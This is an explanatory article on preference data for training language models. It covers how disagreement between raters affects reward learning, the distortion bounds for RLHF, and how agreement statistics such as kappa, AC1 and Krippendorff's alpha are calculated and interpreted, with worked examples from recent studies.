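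Language models make this problem more likely because they often produce several paraphrases of the same answer, and each paraphrase adds to that answer's share of the pool. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with close neighbors. The developer has to decide how to measure closeness.

Shirali and colleagues tested how often the order changes with real opinions, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much each political group valued each answer and varied how often each answer appeared in the pool. The order could change in 306 questions (20%), and the top answer could change in 136 (9%). In half of those 306 questions, moving less than 23% of the pool from some answers to others was enough to change the order. Survey answers are a rough stand-in for model responses, since a survey question offers a few fixed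 options and a language model can write endless variations.

### Why average value can't be learned from anonymous data

Shirali and colleagues prove that if there are at least two types of rater, no training formula can always recover the order of average values from anonymous comparisons, even one that avoids the Borda count. Differences between raters create this problem with just one prompt and two responses, whereas Whitfill and Slocum's theorem needed two prompts.

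Suppose 32.4% of raters value A 4 points more than B, and the other 67.6% value B 1 point more than A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first group chooses A 98% of the time and the second chooses it 27% of the time, so A gets 50% of the votes even though its average value is 0.62 points higher. Swapping the names of the responses makes B's average 0.62 points higher but leaves the vote at 50%. The labels from these two populations are identical, so any method must choose the same response for both.

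This happens because σ flattens out as the difference in value grows. A difference of 1 point moves the chance of choosing A 23 percentage points away from 50%, and a difference of 4 points moves it 48, so a preference four times as strong has only about twice the effect. *The Sign Estimator* likewise finds that standard fitting can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

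Labels from every type of rater on each comparison would be enough to find the average preference across types. In the Bradley–Terry model, a rater's odds of choosing A over B are e^g, where g is how much more the rater values A. Multiplying the odds for all types gives the odds that a unanimous vote favors A. This product depends only on the sum of the g values, so unanimous votes reveal their average. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, a loss that trains the language model directly can reliably find the best average only if it discards every comparison on which the types disagree. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores makes use of those comparisons, but it takes more resources and requires knowing each rater's type.

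The practical loss may be modest. One partly artificial test used chatbot comparisons relabeled to reflect three invented types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the true average on 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 93.9% for one trained on unanimous labels.

### Distortion and the 2026 revision

Distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value that a method achieves, shows how bad the outcome can get. The rough bounds that Halpern and colleagues report come from Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, who also give precise formulas. As before, a larger η means that raters' choices follow their values more closely. (Gölz and colleagues write β for η, but here β is the strength of the KL penalty.) If each rater gives one comparison, no method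 can guarantee a distortion below

D = (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)).

Without a KL penalty, standard reward learning has a distortion of at most D².

| η | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee (D) | Upper bound for standard reward learning (D²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

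At η = 5, even the best method can end up with only about 40% of the achievable average value. Standard reward learning is guaranteed to achieve at least 16% of it.

The proof of the lower bound uses an unusual population. At η = 5, for example, 2.5% of raters might value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining raters value it at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. Every comparison then splits 50/50, so no method can find the special response among many. Its average value is 0.025, about 2.5 times the 0.010 of the others. But the absolute loss is only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, because most raters get almost nothing from any response.

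A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion, D. It looks for a language model whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any rival model that stays equally close to the starting model. It does this without giving each response a score.

Standard RLHF can do much worse when a limit on KL divergence keeps the language model near its starting point. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with η. In a version of their construction with η = 5, 97.5% of raters value a favorite response at 1, a decent one at 0.2 and a niche one at 0. The other 2.5% value the niche response at 1 and the other two at 0. The niche response wins 3.1% of its comparisons with the favorite, and the decent one wins 3.0%. If the favorite makes up 99.5% of the pool, these two rates determine the order, so the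 niche response scores higher than the decent one.

Suppose the starting model almost never writes the favorite, and the KL limit prevents it from learning to. Training can then favor only the niche response or the decent one. It favors the niche response, even though the decent one has nearly eight times the average value (0.195 versus 0.025).

This failure occurs only when the comparison data consists almost entirely of a response that the starting model hardly ever writes. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, centers on this mismatch. Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

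Oko and colleagues studied RLHF with clipping, which limits the range of the scores. They found that the exponential growth in distortion comes from the mismatch and isn't inherent to RLHF. In a representative case, distortion grows roughly as η × B, where B is the natural logarithm of the maximum factor by which a response's frequency can differ between the comparison data and the starting model's output. B is about 3 for a factor of 20 and about 7 for a factor of 1,000. With no mismatch, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best any method can guarantee.

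For a general audience, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the model trained in the matched case as nearly as useful on average as the best possible model. That is more optimistic than the theorem, because even the best guarantee at η = 5 is a distortion of 2.53. The revision still removes the most alarming result for developers who collect comparisons of their own model's responses. It is less reassuring for those who reuse comparisons of another model's responses, because the mismatch may be larger.

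### When richer formats help

Some comparison formats can reveal hidden types of rater even when no rater answers the same question twice. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, assume that a rater's value for a response is a weighted sum of its features, such as relevance and style, and that the weights differ between raters. They prove that one two-way comparison per rater can't identify the mix of weights, even with infinitely many raters, but that one "ternary" preference per rater, over three responses, can.

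They use "ternary" to mean that the rater sees three responses and picks the best, without ranking the other two. *TODO*, a paper on training with ties, instead uses the word for a choice between A, B and a tie.

Suppose raters care only about length. Half of them value a long, a medium and a short response at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half have the opposite values. Every two-way comparison splits 50/50, as it would if nobody cared about length. But when raters pick the best of three, the long and short responses each get 44% of the choices and the medium one gets 12%. Indifferent raters would give each response 33%.

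The proof requires responses that vary enough in their features, and raters whose types are unrelated to the prompts and responses they see. It also assumes that choices among three responses follow the same formula as the first step of the Plackett–Luce model. Saravanan and colleagues make no such assumptions about how people choose, which is why they need repeats. Picking the best of three also does not distinguish unsure raters from indifferent ones, because both have weights of zero in this model.

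Linking two different comparisons by the same rater can also help distinguish disagreement from indifference. In the length example, a rater who picks long over medium will probably pick medium over short. Raters favor the longer response both times or the shorter response both times in 79% of cases, compared with 50% if they are indifferent. A dataset loses this pattern if it drops the rater IDs, which can be anonymous.

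*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* proves that two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the whole mix of raters in a related model, and that one is enough to maximize average value. The second result doesn't contradict Shirali and colleagues' impossibility proof, because this model gives every rater's set of weights the same overall length. That removes the differences in strength that caused the problem.

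Identifying rater types in theory is easier than learning them from a limited dataset. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated three personality types, two of them exact opposites, with each rater giving one preference, and trained a set of language models to serve them. For the two opposite types, the best model predicted 58% of choices after training on best-of-three data, compared with 52% and 55% after training on two-way comparisons. For the third type, its accuracy was slightly lower with best-of-three data (63%) than with two-way comparisons (65%). Models trained with the true types known reached 71–77%.

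## How agreement between raters is calculated and read

Developers rarely ask a rater the same question twice, so most published figures show only how often different raters agree. These figures mix inconsistency in each rater's own answers with persistent disagreement between raters, and only repeating comparisons with the same raters can separate the two. They also depend on which statistic the researcher picks.

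### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 comparisons:

| | Rater 2 chooses A | Rater 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 chooses A | 40 | 15 |
| Rater 1 chooses B | 15 | 30 |

They agree on 70 of the 100 comparisons, but they would sometimes agree even if neither had read the responses. Each rater chose A 55 times. Two people who chose at random at that rate would both pick A 30.25% of the time and both pick B 20.25% of the time, a total of 50.5%. Cohen's kappa, introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

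κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e the agreement expected by chance. Here κ is (0.700 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or 0.39. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, recommends publishing a confidence interval with each one. For these 100 comparisons, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.21 to 0.58.

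Now suppose both raters choose A much more often:

| | Rater 2 chooses A | Rater 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 chooses A | 80 | 9 |
| Rater 1 chooses B | 9 | 2 |

Agreement rises to 82%, but kappa falls to 0.08 because each rater chose A 89 times, which would produce 80.4% agreement by chance. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, a 2026 paper on AI harms, kappa was 0.000 on some subsets because one rater gave the same answer every time. If the other rater gives that answer 95% of the time, observed and chance agreement are both 95%, so kappa is 0.

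Statisticians disagree about whether this is a flaw. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) describes both positions. The statistician Kilem Gwet objects that kappa estimates chance agreement as if raters had assigned every label at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to show with any measure when nearly all the items are alike. The lopsided table partly supports both positions. A new rater like these two would reproduce most of the labels, but the two raters chose B on the same comparison only twice, when chance would give 1.2, so they barely agree on which comparisons are the exceptions.

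Gwet's alternative, AC1, has the same form as kappa but a different chance term, P_e. With two options, P_e is 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of all labels that favor A. It never exceeds 0.5, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out. AC1 is 0.41 for the balanced table, close to kappa, and 0.78 for the lopsided one.

### Why random placement simplifies kappa

With preference data, a table may be lopsided only because of how the researcher named the responses. Suppose A always stands for the newer of two language models in the lopsided table. If the researcher instead places the responses left and right at random and records "left" or "right", about half of the labels switch columns. The expected counts become 41 both left, 41 both right, and 9 for each kind of disagreement. The judgments haven't changed and agreement is still 82%, but kappa is now 0.64.

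Under random placement, each rater chooses the left response about half the time, unless the rater favors one side of the screen. P_e is then close to 0.5, and the formula reduces to

κ ≈ 2P_o − 1.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* reports 71.4% agreement and a kappa of 0.428, exactly the value this shortcut gives. For such data, kappa is percent agreement on a different scale and adds no information. A kappa calculated with the two responses in random order also isn't comparable with one calculated with the responses labeled by model.

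### Statistics for other kinds of judgment

| Statistic | Data it suits | Number of raters |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Any labels | Two, or an average over pairs |
| Cohen's kappa | Unordered labels | Two |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered grades | Two |
| Fleiss' kappa | Unordered labels, the same number for each item | Three or more |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Unordered, ordered or numerical labels, with gaps allowed | Two or more |
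| Gwet's AC1 | Unordered labels, including lopsided ones | Two or more |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores | Two or more |
| Kendall's W | Rankings | Two or more |

Fleiss' kappa uses the share of rater pairs that agree on each item. If three raters split two to one, one of the three pairs agrees, so the item's agreement is one third. It estimates chance agreement from all raters' pooled labels.

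Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

D_o is the average distance between two labels for the same item, and D_e is the average distance between two labels drawn from the whole dataset. For unordered labels the distance is 0 or 1, and for numerical scores it is usually the squared difference. The balanced table has D_o = 0.30 and D_e = 0.497, so α is 0.40. Alpha still works when raters skip items, which is one reason *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) used it to test whether a language model could replace a human rater.

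Alpha is only approximately equivalent to Cohen's kappa for two raters with no missing labels, although James calls them equivalent. Alpha pools the two raters' labels to estimate chance agreement, while kappa uses each rater's labels separately. If one rater chooses A 80 times in 100, the other chooses it 40 times, and they agree on 60 comparisons (40 for A and 20 for B), kappa is 0.29 and alpha is 0.17.

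Ties also affect measured agreement. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five raters compared 120 pairs of answers and reached an alpha of 0.47. In 63% of their disagreements, one rater chose a tie and the other preferred one answer. When both raters preferred one answer, kappa averaged 0.68. The researchers coded each verdict as the name of the preferred model or as a tie, which gave seven possible labels across the dataset, although a rater had only three choices for any pair. This coding lowers the agreement expected by chance, which raises alpha.

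Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale:

κ_w = 1 − (sum of w × observed share) / (sum of w × share expected by chance).

The sums run over all combinations of two grades, and the penalty w is the distance between them or its square. This penalty can mislead on a scale of preference strength. On the eight-point form, two raters who give grades 4 and 5 prefer different responses, but because their grades are only one step apart, they are penalized less than two raters who prefer the same response and give it grades of 5 and 8, which are three steps apart. Two raters could therefore have a good weighted kappa while often disagreeing about which response is better.

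Pooling different questions can inflate any of these figures. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026), five experts graded answers on four qualities. Fleiss' kappa was 0.63 for completeness and between 0.12 and 0.27 for the other three, so the average was at most 0.32. When the researchers pooled all four, kappa was 0.54, because differences between the qualities then counted as agreement beyond chance.

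The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. If r is the ICC for one rater, the ICC for the average of k raters is

r_k = k·r / [1 + (k − 1)·r].

*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) reports a single-rater reliability of 0.37 for fluency in a test of spoken English. For 80 raters, the formula gives 0.98, consistent with the 0.976–0.980 the researchers measured for 80-rater averages. Raters don't have to agree with each other for their average to be reliable. Two firmly opposed groups will produce a stable average if enough people from each take part.

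Kendall's W measures how closely m raters agree on the order of n items. Let S be the sum of squared differences between each item's total rank and the average total. Then

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)].

W is 1 when all raters give the same order. Unlike kappa, it is not corrected for chance, so m unrelated rankings give an average W of 1/m. Gan, Mooney and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards*, found values between 0.51 and 0.65 for four experts who judged sets of five data-analysis reports, compared with the average of 0.25 expected from four unrelated rankings. If there are no ties, the average rank correlation between two raters is (mW − 1) / (m − 1), so these values correspond to average correlations of only 0.35 to 0.53.

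### Nine figures for the same raters

*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026), a study of search results from September 2026, shows how far these statistics can differ. The researchers paid 46 contractors to grade, from 0 to 4, how well documents met a search request. Each document received at least three grades, and the raters didn't know which search system had returned which document. The researchers then used each rater's grades to calculate which of two systems' top-five lists that rater preferred.

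| Judgment | Statistic | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Grade from 0 to 4 | Two raters within one grade of each other | 77.8% |
| Grade from 0 to 4 | Krippendorff's alpha, squared distances | 0.571 |
| Grade from 0 to 4 | ICC for one rater | 0.572 |
| Grade from 0 to 4 | Gwet's AC2 (AC1 for ordered grades) | 0.630 |
| Grade from 0 to 4 | ICC for the average of a panel | 0.802 |
| Preferred list | Percent agreement | 72.1% |
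| Preferred list | Fleiss' kappa | 0.421 |
| Whether a document fully resolves the request | Fleiss' kappa | 0.411 |
| Whether a document fully resolves the request | Gwet's AC1 | 0.846 |

Alpha and the single-rater ICC are almost equal because both compare squared differences between grades for one document with those across all documents. Averaging, not better raters, explains the panel's higher figure of 0.802, since putting r = 0.572 and k = 3 into the ICC formula gives 0.80. Schmidt and colleagues use the averaged grades as their document labels, so the panel ICC is the relevant figure for them. The single-rater figure applies to datasets that store one rater's judgment per item.

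The widest gap between kappa and AC1 is on a yes-or-no question where only 11.8% of the answers were yes. Kappa is 0.411 and AC1 is 0.846. Both coefficients imply that raters gave the same answer about 88% of the time. They differ because the estimate of chance agreement is 79% for kappa and 21% for AC1. Readers can calculate both coefficients from the raw agreement and the share of yes answers, so publishing those two numbers is more useful than choosing between the coefficients.

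### Conventional cut-offs

Researchers often describe agreement with a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. On this scale, a kappa of up to 0.20 means slight agreement, 0.21–0.40 fair, 0.41–0.60 moderate, 0.61–0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch offered the scale as a guideline and admitted that its boundaries were arbitrary.

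McHugh later proposed a stricter scale, on which a kappa of 0.40–0.59 is weak and 0.60–0.79 is moderate. *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* reports McHugh's argument that calling 61% agreement "substantial" could mislead in a clinical laboratory, where an error rate of about 40% would matter. However, a kappa of 0.61 on balanced two-way data means that raters agreed about 80% of the time, not 61%. The disagreement rate isn't an error rate either, since at least one of two disagreeing raters may be right.

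Krippendorff usually advises relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.80. On balanced comparisons, alphas of 0.80 and 0.667 require about 90% and 83% agreement. The 72.6% agreement that Ouyang and colleagues measured corresponds to an alpha of only about 0.45. Labels for levels of agreement also don't carry over from one statistic to another. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the Landis–Koch labels to AC1. Doing so would label the 0.846 above "almost perfect" agreement, although the kappa for the same answers is only moderate.

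No single agreement cut-off can fit every use of the labels. A benchmark with one label per item needs each label to be dependable. A reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, so random mistakes partly cancel out, and data with low agreement can still be useful for training. Persistent disagreement doesn't cancel out, because more labels from the same population will reproduce it. James cites researchers who want to replace fixed cut-offs with benchmarks based on replication, in which a second group of raters labels the same items.

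### What agreement implies for a reward model's accuracy

Disagreement also limits how well any model can predict a rater's choice. Suppose the model doesn't know which rater will judge a comparison, and let m be the share of raters who choose the more popular response. The best prediction is always that response, which is right with probability m. Two randomly chosen raters agree with probability

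a = m² + (1 − m)², which gives m = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

If every comparison is equally contested, this m is the highest possible accuracy, which is 84% at 73% agreement. At the other extreme, 46% of comparisons are unanimous and 54% are coin flips. Agreement is again 73%, but the best accuracy is now 0.46 + 0.54/2, or 73%. All other mixtures with the same agreement fall between these limits, because the square-root curve flattens as a grows, so variation between comparisons lowers the average m.

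Many studies measure accuracy against a majority label instead. Voting removes some noise, so the ceiling can be higher:

| Agreement between two raters | Best accuracy for one random rater's label | Best accuracy for a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60–72% | 60–81% |
| 73% | 73–84% | 73–93% |
| 80% | 80–89% | 80–96% |

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* describes its 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound for any model trained on its labels. Each label is the majority vote of at least three experts. With three votes, the bound could be anywhere from 71% to 92%, depending on how disagreement is spread over the comparisons. The rubric generator's 65.7% accuracy may therefore be further below the bound than the paper suggests.

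Rater agreement can also be overstated. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked panels of five designers to judge AI-generated graphics. They report that one designer matched the majority of the other four 74.1% of the time. But their formula divides the larger vote by five, which counts the designer's own vote, and five people flipping coins would average 69% on it. The published vote splits imply an accuracy of about 60% against the other four, counting a tie as half right. A small model trained on the dataset matched the five-person majority 61.1% of the time. The two targets differ slightly, but the model appears to be about as accurate as a single designer, rather than 13 points worse as the 74.1% figure would suggest.

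### Causes of high and low agreement

James distinguishes reliability, which means that raters apply a standard consistently, from validity, which means that the standard measures what the researcher intended. A developer who told raters always to prefer the longer response would get nearly perfect agreement but a poor measure of quality. Raters with similar backgrounds can also agree because they share a bias. James adds that tight deadlines can also make raters agree by pushing them toward superficial judgments.

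Rewriting the instructions can raise agreement considerably. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), clearer guidelines raised the share of unanimous judgments about correctness from 61% to 75%. This is probably an improvement, since raters should apply one standard when judging correctness. On a matter of taste, the same increase could mean that raters were following the instructions instead of their own preferences. An outsider would need to read the instructions to tell which had happened, because the agreement figure would be the same.

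Removing raters who disagree also raises agreement. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* started with six raters and left out the one who agreed least with the others. That person may have been careless or may have held a view that many users share.

Vague instructions, inattentive raters, and the choice of items can all lower agreement. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* kept only the two best reports for each query, because the model would learn little from a strong report paired with an obviously weak one. Raters find it hard to agree on such close pairs. Agreement in that dataset was lowest for the arts (a kappa of 0.35) and highest for law (0.50), which is consistent with taste causing some of the disagreement.

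To find out why their designers disagreed, Zhu and colleagues looked for cycles, in which the majority prefers image 1 to image 2, image 2 to image 3, and image 3 to image 1. They found no more cycles than random rankings would produce, and concluded that the designers did not form factions. Three or more factions can create cycles, but the test can't rule out two. If five raters belong to two factions, each with a consistent order, the larger faction wins every vote and no cycle appears.

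## What repeated labelling of the same responses has found

Measuring disagreement requires several labels for the same responses. The early RLHF papers collected these on small samples. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and Stiennon and colleagues found that single raters agreed with researchers 72% of the time. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported 63% agreement with their raters in 2022, as de Langis, Walker and colleagues note in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025). Later studies have used more raters for each comparison, and a few have asked the same people to label again.

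### Agreement levels by dataset

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, released every rater's label for two datasets that had previously offered only combined labels. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. They chose a winner or a tie, and marked whether the winner was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference between the two scores in a pair as a slight preference and a larger one as significant.

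A pair of responses counts as diverging if raters preferred different responses and at least one rater had a significant preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverge, and in HelpSteer2, 24% do. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who found it significantly better. The original HelpSteer2 release leaves out pairs with high disagreement, so measuring agreement on that release would overestimate it.

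The share of diverging pairs depends on how many raters judge each pair. Suppose all raters share one preference and each picks the wrong response 12% of the time. Two raters would split on 21% of pairs, four raters on 40% and ten raters on 72%. Taken alone, MultiPref's 39% could therefore come from a modest error rate, without any persistent disagreement.

De Langis and colleagues had three people on the crowdsourcing site Prolific judge each of 1,000 pairs from the "helpful" part of the public Anthropic dataset. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25, which corresponds to about 63% agreement between two raters. The new labels matched the original ones 59% of the time.

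Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, had people relabel stored human comparisons without help from language models. The new labels matched the stored ones on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective pairs. The original raters had been allowed to use search engines and language models, so some mismatches may come from the difference in tools. They had also discarded pairs they couldn't decide, which raises agreement. The 5-point gap is probably too small for taste to be the main cause of disagreement. But language models had sorted the pairs into objective and subjective, and human checkers accepted only 87% of the sorting.

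*TaP* (2025) reports human agreement close to 80% on 300 pairs, with ties allowed. In Zhu and colleagues' study, panels of five designers agreed much less. They were unanimous on 17% of image pairs, split four to one on 36% and split three to two on 47%. Random choices would produce these results 6%, 31% and 63% of the time.

Some studies report much higher numbers because they measure the reliability of combined ratings instead. *LLMAdBench* (2026), on advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its human labels into random halves and found that the pooled preferences estimated from each half were almost the same. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses, and the intraclass correlation for their average rating was 0.996.

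| Source | Judgment | Raters per item | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | Comparison with ties and two strengths | 4 | Weighted kappa | 0.268 |
| Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Difference between two scores | 3–5 | Weighted kappa | 0.389 |
| de Langis and colleagues | Comparison of helpfulness | 3 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.25 |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | Relabelled comparison | Not stated | Match with stored label | 81% objective, 76% subjective |
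| *TaP* | Comparison with ties | Not stated | Percent agreement | Close to 80% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Comparison of AI-made graphics | 5 | One rater against a majority that includes that rater | 74.1% |
| *LLMAdBench* | Comparison of ad placements | Pooled | Split-half reliability | 0.966–0.975 |
| *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* | Scores for responses | 9 | ICC for the average | 0.996 |

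The figures in the last column measure different things, so they don't rank these datasets by quality. An alpha of 0.25 describes individual raters' single choices, while a split-half reliability of 0.97 describes a pooled result. *LLMAdBench* states that its figure is not a ceiling on human performance.

A few of the results convert to a common scale, the chance that two raters favor the same response. That chance is 73% for Ouyang and colleagues' contractors, about 63% for the Prolific raters and about 58% for the designers. The tasks still differ, since the contractors had guidelines and training, while the designers judged images on matters such as color harmony.

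### Why raters disagreed in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to test whether they applied the list the same way. A pair could have several causes.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
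|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
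| Refusals | Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements, broken output and other errors | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160%, so the average pair had about 1.6 causes. When the researchers counted only identical sets of causes as agreement, kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. With partial credit for overlapping sets, alpha was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. Only the MultiPref alpha reaches 0.667, the minimum Krippendorff recommends for even tentative conclusions.

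Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects "individual predilections rather than annotator errors". Their frequencies support part of this. The coders named an error in the responses as a cause in 14% of the MultiPref disagreements and 24% of the HelpSteer2 ones. These figures are rough because the samples are small. Even if all 100 HelpSteer2 pairs count, the 95% interval for the HelpSteer2 figure runs from about 17% to 33%.

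But the "errors" class covers mistakes in the responses, not mistakes by the raters. The text doesn't show whether a rater skipped a paragraph or clicked the wrong button. Two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so a coder can usually find a reason for the disagreement afterwards. Coding pairs on which all raters agreed would give a baseline. If 40% of those pairs also differed noticeably in length, length would explain much less of the disagreement in the diverging pairs.

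The coding also cannot show that a preference is stable. Someone who likes short answers on Monday and long ones on Thursday would produce the same entries in the table as two people with fixed, opposite tastes. The selection of pairs does support the researchers' interpretation. They left out pairs with only slight preferences, where random choices are probably most common, and raters had strong opposing preferences in more than a tenth of each dataset. Taste is a plausible cause of many of these disagreements, but the share it accounts for is unknown.

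De Langis and colleagues studied how people read responses before choosing between them. Their form blurred all the text, and raters moved the mouse over words to reveal them. Raters who disagreed with each other were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two responses. They also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315 for raters who agreed. Both are signs of indecision, which suggests that some of the disagreement is noise. However, the difference in speed is small, and rereading in general was more common among raters who agreed.

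The same recordings show how raters could make mistakes. Raters often skipped the later parts of a response, especially the one they rejected. One rater could therefore be influenced by a false statement near the end that another rater missed. Zhang and colleagues would classify that disagreement under errors if a coder noticed the statement, and under length or format if not.

### Asking the same people again

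*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, includes a small test–retest experiment. Participants compared pairs of responses to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. The model had used stored personal information for only one response in each pair. Participants could rate either response "much better" or "slightly better", or rate the two "about the same". Ten people returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier answers.

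| First answer | Same response preferred again | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–75% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60–84% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57–78% |

These intervals treat the 75 comparisons as independent. They came from only ten people, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

A rate of 68% is further above chance than a comparison with a coin flip suggests, because the second answer could also be a tie. In the study's full dataset, 18% of judgments were ties, and someone who answered at random with that share of ties would pick the original response again only 41% of the time. The other 32% of repeats include changes to "about the same" as well as reversals.

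Strong preferences were more stable than slight ones, which would make sense if raters choose more arbitrarily when two responses seem close. The gap was 15 points, with a 95% interval from about −7 to 37, so this test can't establish the pattern. The researchers still acted on it by training and testing their reward model only on "much better" judgments, which left 291 pairs. They couldn't have chosen which labels to trust this way if they had recorded only the winner of each comparison.

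Each participant judged responses to their own questions, so the study has repeat judgments but no disagreement between raters to compare them with. Without both, nobody can calculate τ, the amount of persistent disagreement. De Langis and colleagues report 37% disagreement between raters but have no repeat judgments. If each of their raters would have reversed 30% of their own choices, τ would be only 0.14. With 10% reversals, it would be 0.54.

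*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistent raters were with each other and with themselves, though for similarity rather than preference. Eight people rated how alike two responses were on a five-point scale, with three people rating each of 90 pairs. Each person also rated three pairs a second time in the same session, with the responses swapped and at least 12 other items in between.

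| Judgment | Identical rating on repeat | Within one point on repeat | Two raters within one point | Alpha between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall similarity | 16 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 78.1% | 0.373 |
| Similarity of form | 18 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 84.1% | 0.606 |
| Similarity of meaning | 19 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 81.5% | 0.329 |

Ratings of meaning were the most repeatable but had the lowest alpha between raters. Carelessness would have lowered repeatability as well as alpha. The pattern is consistent with each rater having a settled but different idea of what "the same meaning" is. With 24 repeats in one sitting, memory may account for some of the consistency. Preferences between two responses may also be less stable than judgments of how alike they are.

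### Conflicts between scores and comparisons

A retest can also change the form of the question. If a rater gives response A a higher score than response B, the same rater should choose A in a direct comparison. Psychologists have known since a 1971 study by Lichtenstein and Slovic that people sometimes do the opposite.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of collecting feedback on language models. Raters either scored each response on its own or saw two responses side by side and scored each from 1 to 7. When the researchers converted both sets of scores into preferences, the two sets conflicted on 58% of 500 comparisons. Equal scores probably explain part of this. A 58% conflict rate would be strange if ties were impossible, but with three possible outcomes (A, B or a tie), two unrelated sets of answers can conflict on up to two-thirds of comparisons.

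Bansal and colleagues suggest that people attend to different qualities when they see responses together. A reader may think a response is complete until they see another that includes a detail it lacks. Neither rating responses separately nor comparing them is plainly the right method, since a chatbot user normally sees one response, while a developer choosing between two needs to know which is better.

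People also use scales in very different ways. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged visual quality both by scoring items and by comparing them. One expert's scores averaged 2.30 on a five-point scale and another's 3.65. The share of scores that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81% across experts. Individual experts' rankings correlated with the group's ranking at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared items and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they scored them. Designers in Zhu and colleagues' study also differed widely when they checked images for content that didn't match the brief, with one reporting major faults in 3% of images and another in 26%.

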